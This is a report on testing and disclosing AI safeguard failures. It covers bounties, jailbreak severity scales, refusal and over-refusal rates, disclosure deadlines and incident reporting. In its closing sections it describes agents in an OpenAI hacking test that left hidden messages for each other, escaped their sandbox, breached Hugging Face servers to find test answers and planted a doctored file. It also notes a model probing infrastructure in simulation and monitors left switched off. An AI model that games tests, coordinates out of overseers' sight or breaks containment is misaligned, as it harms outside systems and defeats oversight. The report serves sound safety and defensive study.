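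|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Internal red teams, automated attackers, outside benchmark makers | The model refuses a high share of adversarial requests without help from other safeguards |
| The safeguards around it, such as filters and monitors | Hired red-team companies, government institutes, bug-bounty participants, automated attackers | Nobody finds a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help |
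| The infrastructure that holds the weights | Security staff, hired penetration testers, participants in a separate bug bounty | Testers cannot reach the weights or break out of an isolated environment |

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably produce forbidden answers whatever the request. The company's security bounty covers infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks. Some failures fit neither programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one in which contractors needed no jailbreak because an internal setting had disabled the filters.

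Penetration testers try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. In 2024 Anthropic planned to have them simulate disloyal employees and attacks through software suppliers. Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of data centres in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI red-teamed its research environments during the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face incident. That testing missed at least one way out of those environments, because a research model still gained limited internet access in September.

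Hired experts often have more access than a real attacker would. Four private companies tested Astra's safeguards through an interface that showed which stage of the defences had blocked a request. OpenAI's internal red team could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' written policies. This access makes weaknesses easier to find, so a failed attack by these testers is better evidence that the safeguards are strong than a failed attack by an ordinary user.

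Bounty participants have less access, but there are more of them and they may try things staff would not think of. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in February 2025, in which people attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these filters on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The challenge had eight levels, and 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. HackerOne reports that four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and two combined several narrower ones.

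Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the same generation of filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Both results can be true, because this rate is an average over many attacks, while a bounty shows what the best attackers can do. A developer worried about catastrophe has more reason to care about the best attackers.

### Which jailbreaks count

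Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it believes they pose the greatest risk of real harm. A novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, and without a universal jailbreak they might have to find a new way past the filters for each one.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version of the filters that needs less compute and refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. An attack that got such answers to only seven would not have counted as a failure of the filters. This criterion is reasonable if the concern is novices, but an expert stuck on one step may need only one answer.

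OpenAI first looks at how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks, which it calls coverage gain. If there is any, testers measure how much the jailbreak reduces the model's ability, since a jailbroken model that writes faulty code is less useful to an attacker. For cybersecurity, they screen each jailbreak on part of ExploitBench, the test of writing attacks for known flaws, and then run the whole benchmark to help decide the jailbreak's severity.

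### How a developer fixes a jailbreak

The developer first has to reproduce a jailbreak, so OpenAI asks its testers to submit a record of each attack. Staff grade the severity and then change the model, the filters or both. In 2024, Anthropic planned to patch the weakness, then retrain the filters and test them against the new attack. Until a patch was ready, staff could adjust the model's instructions. OpenAI runs a response programme around the clock.

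The developer then adds the jailbreak to a collection that it tries again on later models and safeguards. This is called regression testing, and it is necessary because a later change can reopen an old weakness. Developers also need to test variations of each jailbreak, since a filter may have learned to recognise one wording but not the method behind it.

When OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards in place, neither old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful attack on ExploitBench. But a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing.

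Stronger safeguards can also block legitimate work. SecureBio, the non-profit that tested Astra's knowledge of biology, found that with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. In cybersecurity, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. Approved accounts are therefore valuable to attackers, and OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model.

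A jailbreak test that doesn't check whether a model also refuses harmless requests would give full marks to a model that refused everything. OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, got some of its high scores because it tends to refuse requests in general. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

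### A shared severity scale

Developers and researchers often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, he complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute the severity and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards.

In June 2026, after export controls led to a brief suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the episode had shown that the industry lacked a consistent approach to jailbreaks, and that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

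Anthropic's draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many different attack tasks does it work on?
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

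The sum determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0.

The same jailbreak can therefore get different ratings at different times. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Just before the flaw became public in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated level 0.

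Adding the scores can hide an extreme danger. A jailbreak that scored 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else would have the same total as one that scored 1 on each question, though the first might let an expert carry out a devastating attack. Anthropic therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum, which staff can raise if, for instance, the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or has no quick fix.

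Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. If companies adopt a common scale, they and governments can compare jailbreaks. They would still have to decide who does the scoring, because a developer that grades its own product has a reason to give low scores. Anthropic's ban on lowering the calculated level helps only if the initial scores are honest.

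### What Astra's refusal rates show

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers had written to break earlier GPT models. It ran the tests without the public product's filters and other protections, so the figures measure only each model's own resistance.

| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
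|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

For cybersecurity, the 95% confidence interval is 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But the intervals apply only to attacks like those in the test set, which is fixed and contains only known attacks. An attacker who invents a new method may do much better.

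The design also exaggerates the improvement. The attackers were trying to break earlier models, so the set contains many prompts that exploit those models' weaknesses. OpenAI warns that Sol's refusal rate of 5.8% on high-risk biology doesn't mean it helps with most such requests in normal use. If the attackers had written their prompts to break Astra, its scores would presumably be lower too.

Astra may also have simply learned to recognise the attacks. OpenAI responds that half of the prompts came from an attacker it had not used to create training data. It published one score for both halves, but even if all of Astra's failures on the cyber prompts were in the unfamiliar half, Astra would have refused 83% of that half. This is good evidence that the training generalised to at least one new attacker, although an AI attacker from the same company may resemble the familiar ones.

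OpenAI also used attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. In this test, the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to real life, where an attacker can keep trying. Astra again did better than earlier models. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, ran a test using instructions hidden in files and web pages. It estimated that attackers allowed 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27% against Sol.

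Cybersecurity was Astra's weakest subject in the fixed tests and is the only area where OpenAI rates the model Critical. OpenAI responds that the public product has further layers of safeguards. For example, a hypothetical filter that caught 90% of the attacks the model failed to refuse would let through only 0.85% of the original attacks, provided the two layers fail independently. In biology, OpenAI tries to make independent failure more likely by training the model's refusals separately from the filters.

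### When testers find nothing

The four companies that OpenAI hired found no jailbreaks in Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search, which had more access, found several that needed fixing. So when one group of testers finds no serious jailbreaks, that is weak evidence that none exist.

When red-teaming finds no complete success, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the search. Suppose that each hour of red-teaming has the same small chance of producing a complete success. After 1,700 hours without one, as in the tests of Anthropic's newer filters, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 ÷ 1,700 per hour, or one success every 570 hours. Fifteen people working full time would put in that many hours in a week. The bound is even less reassuring if many of the testers were less skilled than a serious attacker or gave up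 early.

Bounty results are especially hard to interpret because participants usually earn nothing unless they succeed. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong, or the best researchers may have found better-paid work. Larger rewards make the second explanation less likely. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system.

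Outside experts can find weaknesses quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Today reports that the testing took about six hours.

One way to measure the strength of a safeguard is by how much it costs to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models by how much it costs to reliably get their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers broke the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons also show how much safeguards differ between companies, which a developer can't learn by testing only its own models.

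### Automated red-teaming

Developers increasingly use AI to test safeguards more extensively than people can. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 23 years. This total includes only the computing power for the model under attack, not for its attackers. It shows that OpenAI tried hard, but many of those hours may have been spent on similar attacks.

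Anthropic has compared automated attackers directly with people. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The comparison used bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September and tested eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had lasted weeks or months.

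This test is demanding in one respect, because the system had to match the best person on each question, not the average participant. The speed also matters, since Anthropic can test a new filter in two days instead of waiting for a bounty to finish. But the 24 results are not independent, because they involve only eight questions and a technique that works on one generation of filters may well work on the next. The bounties' length is also a poor measure of how many hours people worked.

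Anthropic judged its own results and has promised a longer account. It is important that this account include how many different techniques the automated system and people each found. If the system produced the best answer to every question with one technique, but people found several others that also needed fixing, Anthropic would still need the bounties.

Comparisons of safeguards also depend on how testers define a successful attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful aims. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, and all three models resisted most attacks. A strict rule like this reduces false alarms but may miss answers that would help an attacker.

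Anthropic set its goal because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its bounties could simulate, including large government-backed teams. Its system has outperformed the bounty participants, but Anthropic has not yet tested it against such a team.

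## How vulnerabilities are reported and disclosed

Developers miss some weaknesses in their own tests, so they also rely on outsiders to send them reports of flaws in their models and computer systems, called inbound reports. Developers now send outbound reports too, because their AI models find flaws in other people's software and the developers have to tell whoever maintains it.

The usual practice in both cases is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the responsible party privately and publishes the flaw only after it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. Secrecy gives maintainers a chance to release a fix, or patch, before attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline discourages maintainers from leaving users exposed for years.

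### Reporting a flaw to an AI developer

AI developers treat ordinary security flaws and jailbreaks differently. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in the company's websites and applications, such as one that gives users privileges they should not have. It excludes adversarial testing of models and problems with their answers. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that get models to give information about biological threats.

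OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, as does Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025. OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers have to apply to take part. It may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and it can take specific steps to fix them.

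There is a practical case for these exclusions, because jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary flaws and paying a bounty for every forbidden answer would attract many trivial reports. But the exclusions also keep jailbreaks out of the system that security teams use to track flaws. OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for software flaws, does not cover jailbreaks or other model behaviour. A hospital that builds a service on an OpenAI model therefore cannot look up a known jailbreak as it would a flaw in its database software.

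Researchers who probe a company's systems without permission may break computer crime laws or the company's terms of use. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. To qualify for Anthropic's, researchers must go no further than necessary to prove that a flaw exists, must not keep any data they come across, and must not demand payment as a condition of reporting it. Anthropic alone decides whether they have met the conditions. Its promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies. It also does not protect researchers from having their accounts suspended, which is a risk when their work looks like misuse.

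It is unclear whether Anthropic's safe harbor protects research on jailbreaks, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. OpenAI was more explicit in its 2024 bug bounty rules, which excluded reports about model behaviour but extended safe harbor to people who researched such problems under its policy.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish their findings, but in its bounty rules of May 2026 it asks them to tell nobody until it confirms in writing that they may. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar request and sets no deadline for Anthropic to agree. Researchers who publish anyway can no longer count on Anthropic to presume good faith. But when Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it sets a deadline and may publish without the maintainer's consent. This difference is reasonable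 for a jailbreak that nobody yet knows how to stop, but harder to defend for an ordinary website flaw, which Anthropic should be able to fix as quickly as it expects others to.

### Sharing reports between developers

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to send a separate report to each company. The researcher must then follow several sets of rules, and a company the researcher overlooks may never hear of the flaw.

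*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that the reporting of AI flaws lagged far behind the reporting of software security flaws, and recommended three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including harmful behaviour, and offer legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers.

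The main objection to wider sharing is that it makes leaks more likely. Suppose a central body sends a working jailbreak to 30 organisations, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. The body could reduce this risk by first testing which models the jailbreak works on and sending the details only to the developers of those models. It would then need staff whom competing companies trusted and access to the companies' models.

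Developers might also receive more reports than they can check. Anthropic already reserves the right to close AI-written or theoretical reports to its bug bounty if nobody has validated them. A standard form with steps for reproducing the flaw would help staff sort good reports from bad, but it would also make bad reports easier to produce. If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer cannot update the copies people already have, so an early warning may not lead to a fix.

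These objections are strong for minor flaws, where sharing has little benefit, but weaker for universal jailbreaks that get models to help with weapons, because an attacker who finds one model fixed can try another. Developers have sometimes become more open with experience. Tech Brew reports that companies working with Anthropic's Mythos model had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later adapted so that important findings could reach more defenders.

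### Reporting flaws in other people's software

OpenAI published its first policy for outbound reports in June 2025. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that coordinated disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. OpenAI has since had to use the practice for its own tests, and in September 2026 it was reporting to maintainers the two zero-days that Astra had found during an evaluation.

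The customary disclosure deadline in software security is 90 days, and it has long caused disputes. In 2015, Google and Microsoft clashed when Google applied a rigid 90-day rule and published a flaw, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic also uses 90 days for reports it sends before 1 January 2027, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for later reports. The table compares these deadlines with OpenAI's policy of September 2025 and with the rules used in 2025 by Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days.

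| | Anthropic, from 2027 | OpenAI | Google's Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | No fixed deadline; usually waits for the maintainer's consent | 90 days |
| Extra time | 14 days if the maintainer asks and is making progress | No fixed period | 14 days if a patch is nearly ready |
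| Flaws already under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent | 7 days |
| Full details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | No fixed period | 30 days later, if the patch met the deadline |
| Human check | A security researcher has generally confirmed the finding | A security engineer reviews every report | An expert reviews findings by Big Sleep, Google's AI agent |

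OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no date by which users will learn that their software is unsafe. This suits maintainers who need a long time to fix a difficult flaw, but it serves users less well. OpenAI also keeps broad discretion to publish without consent, for example if a maintainer has not acted diligently or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI's own property. Before a flaw becomes public, OpenAI's staff check whether the company uses the affected software and alert the relevant teams. This is sensible, but it means a developer whose models find many flaws can protect itself weeks before anyone else.

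In July 2025, to give users some warning, Google's Project Zero began announcing which product was affected and when the deadline would expire within about a week of reporting each flaw, without giving technical details. Users can therefore expect a patch, but attackers also learn which product to examine.

### One flaw, day by day

Suppose Claude finds a critical flaw in an image viewer, and Anthropic reports it on Monday 4 January 2027. The table shows how the new policy applies if the maintainer works on a fix and if the maintainer never replies.

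| Day | Date | The maintainer works on a fix | The maintainer never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 January | Anthropic sends a report labelled as AI-discovered, with a suggested patch if it has one | The same |
| 15 | 19 January | The maintainer has confirmed the flaw and is testing a fix | Anthropic refers the flaw to an outside coordinator |
| 30 | 3 February | At the maintainer's request, Anthropic has moved the deadline to 17 February | Anthropic shares details of the flaw publicly |
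| 40 | 13 February | The maintainer releases a patch, and Anthropic shares some details | No patch exists |
| 70 | 15 March | Anthropic publishes the full technical details | No patch exists |

Under the 90-day rule, the deadline would have been 4 April. If Anthropic learned on 24 January that attackers were already using the flaw, it would aim to disclose it within seven days, by 31 January, or by 7 February if the maintainer was working on a fix and needed longer. The January and February dates assume the seven days start when Anthropic learns of the attacks, which the policy does not specify. The shorter deadline would apply even if the maintainer considered the flaw minor. In other disagreements about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer.

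Anthropic does not specify how the "details" it shares at the deadline differ from the "full technical details" it withholds for 30 days after a patch. The difference matters most when there is no patch, because a detailed description would then help attackers more than users. In June 2026, VulnCheck, a security company, complained that the earlier version of the policy contradicted itself, and counted ten findings past the 90-day deadline that Anthropic still had not disclosed. Anthropic may have had good reasons to wait, but a deadline puts less pressure on maintainers if they expect the finder to ignore it.

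### More reports than maintainers can handle

The 90-day deadline dates from a time when finding a serious flaw took an expert days or weeks, so even a busy project received only a few reports at once. AI has changed this. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025.

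Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws that Claude has found in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The figures cover the period up to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
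| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that no one has checked yet. Six outside firms then try to reproduce the candidates and confirm about 94% of those they review. Anthropic prioritises the more serious ones, so the rate might be lower for the rest. The firms count a real bug as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or a maintainer would not consider it worth fixing.

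Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without this outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked reports may contain false positives. If the firms' error rate applied to them too, about 185 of the 3,225 would be false alarms. A large company's security team could tolerate that, but a volunteer can spend an evening on each false alarm.

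Maintainers have patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. The share will probably rise, since many reports may be recent and patches take time. Still, more than 1,400 reports had received no acknowledgement. Under the 2027 policy, Anthropic would normally publish such flaws after 30 or 45 days, even if no patch existed. If maintainers kept responding at this rate, Anthropic could publish hundreds of unpatched flaws.

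A deadline designed for one flaw works badly for a large batch. Suppose a project receives 40 valid reports on the same day and can fix two a week. It will have fixed about 25 after 90 days but only 8 after 30 days, and it will need 20 weeks to fix them all.

Anthropic agrees on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. OpenAI runs a programme called Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI and its partners check findings before maintainers see them and help to write patches and tests. This is more useful than sending reports alone, but it also creates a lot of work. In the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers and AI models found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. No single developer can control the total number of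 reports, because a maintainer who has agreed on a pace with Anthropic may still receive them from OpenAI, Google and many independent researchers.

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers who receive a vulnerability report to reply quickly, explain that they work on the project in their spare time, and promise a first assessment within two weeks only if they can keep that promise. A two-week assessment would use up almost half of Anthropic's new deadline for a critical flaw.

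There is still a good argument for short deadlines. If AI makes a flaw easy for defenders to find, attackers can probably find it too. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently discovers an unpatched flaw, the chance of discovery is about 26% over 30 days and 60% over 90 days. Halving the time to a patch would therefore protect many people, but publishing the flaw before there is a patch would let every attacker learn of it at once. A shorter deadline helps only if it makes maintainers work faster, which depends on whether they have been slow because of neglect or understaffing.

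Anthropic also lets outsiders check part of its record. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it adds a hash to a public ledger. The hash is a string of characters calculated from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the result matches. The ledger held 7,349 entries in November. Publishing the hashes makes it hard for Anthropic to alter a finding afterwards, but the dates in the ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

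### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released patches for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a website's server. Maintainers, security companies and an AI developer had kept the flaws secret for more than two months, but lost control of the information two days before the planned release.

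The maintainers had known about one of the flaws since 2024. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a core developer noticed it while fixing a problem from an earlier security audit. Someone suggested that attackers might be able to exploit it, but nobody could show how. The security team considered several repairs, but one would have broken older programs, another would have made it easier to knock websites offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled repeatedly.

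An AI-assisted finding prompted PHP's maintainers to act on two critical flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with identifying one using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, with finding both independently. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif alerted the PHP Foundation on 11 August, and that OpenAI and Trail of Bits also found the flaws in their own audits. From then on, fixing them was the top priority for the foundation's security staff.

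They planned to publish on 22 October. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies wanted the patches to be available at the moment of disclosure because AI models can turn a newly revealed flaw into an attack so quickly. The secret came out in stages:

- On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' CVE identifiers began to circulate online with an incorrect release time and severity score, but no technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* attributes the leak to someone who did not know about the restrictions.
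- About five hours later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.
- Early on 21 October, according to the PHP Foundation, the software company Chainguard released products containing the fix before the agreed time. Attackers could study them to work out what the fix had changed. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

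The foundation brought the release forward by one day. It decided against releasing the patches immediately because the organisations that distribute PHP were still packaging them, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Hundreds of websites, some run by governments, went offline on the day of the release.

Attackers may not have needed the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the identifiers circulated. Someone might have heard about the flaws privately or found them independently, as several friendly teams had. The early attempts may not have succeeded, since the foundation examined some of the attack programs that circulated on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked.

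The maintainers had a patch ready 71 days after Calif's report, which would have met a 90-day deadline. Anthropic's 2027 deadline for a critical flaw would have expired on 10 September. The standard extension would have moved it to 24 September, still almost four weeks before the patch was ready. Anthropic could have allowed more time under its exception for flaws that are unusually complex to fix. A shorter deadline might have saved a few days, but the team was already treating the work as urgent, and the hard part was finding a repair that did not break other software. However, the two years of delay before August show that a fix can stall when nobody outside the project is waiting for it.

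Secrecy is also becoming less effective, even without leaks. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build working attacks from public clues about a flaw. An open-source patch is one such clue, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Withholding the technical details for 30 days after a patch therefore protects users less than it once did, and they need to install the patch quickly.

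An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 reported versions so old that the PHP project no longer updates them. Not all of these systems were necessarily vulnerable, but Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable ones might never receive a patch. The PHP Foundation has since changed its procedures so that its leaders learn sooner when a fix for a serious flaw stalls. It has also asked the companies that depend on PHP to help pay for its security.

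## What happens when a safeguard fails

A vulnerability is a weakness, and it may never cause harm. PHP's maintainers, for example, knew about one critical flaw for two years before attackers tried to use it. An incident is an event in which a safeguard fails, or a model does something its developer did not authorise, and this causes harm or a serious chance of harm. A bad test result is not an incident as long as the dangerous behaviour stays inside the test. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach surrounding infrastructure in a simulation, OpenAI learned something worrying about the model, but no real system was at risk.

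The Hugging Face case began as a test and became an incident when the models reached real systems. Near misses are harder to classify. In the same month, OpenAI's agents planted a doctored file where the company's other research systems would have trusted it. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the file. A developer that counted only events with victims would miss this one, even though the safeguard had failed.

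### Response plans

The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI responds to incidents. The company may first learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow the internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams contain the damage and investigate the cause, scope and impact, and OpenAI then makes longer-term repairs. The company also checks whether a law or voluntary commitment requires it to tell anyone outside.

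The framework leaves the internal plan to define incidents and their severity grades, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI graded an event correctly. A separate plan covers some cybersecurity incidents. This division caused trouble in July, because a model that hacks its way out of a test concerns both security staff and the researchers who study misbehaviour.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy was organised around emergencies. The company promised to prepare and rehearse procedures for pausing training when a model reached a capability threshold, for responding to a security breach involving model weights, and for dealing with a severe jailbreak of a released model, which might require restricting access to it. None of these scenarios involves a model attacking outside systems during a test, as happened in 2026.

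### Reporting deadlines

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice both set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the voluntary targets for informing the public that OpenAI added in September 2026.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
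| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
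| OpenAI's targets | Case ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| OpenAI's targets | Case that needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |

OpenAI sets no fixed target for larger investigations, which usually involve other companies. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

The legal deadlines run from the time the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that fails to notice one has no deadline to meet. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody,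 so only the fourth kind could apply, and lawyers could argue either way. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI meant the agents in its hacking tests to work separately and without internet access. They could reach one shared service, which let them install software packages. The agents used this service to leave each other messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They were looking for answers to their test questions and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

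The test made the incident more likely. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods. A few recognised that the group was attacking real infrastructure and refused to take part.

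OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed some of the holes and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
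- On 8 July, agents regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, which was one of its customers, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. The following day it connected its own agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

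OpenAI told others quickly once it understood what had happened, but that understanding came almost eight weeks after the first warning. The alert of 27 June is the most troubling part of the record, because detection worked and staff found the right cause, but then treated the activity as a side effect of a hacking test. On 5 July, responders repaired the service but did not grasp what the message board meant. The people who had seen the board in May were on a different team, and the leaders handling the July alert did not know its significance. If California's 15 days had started with the June alert, they would have run out on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

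The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests. OpenAI had concentrated them on internal use and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The reason for switching off filters when measuring a model's ability does not apply to a monitor that only observes.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, an advantage no monitor would have had in July. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, which they had not done in June.

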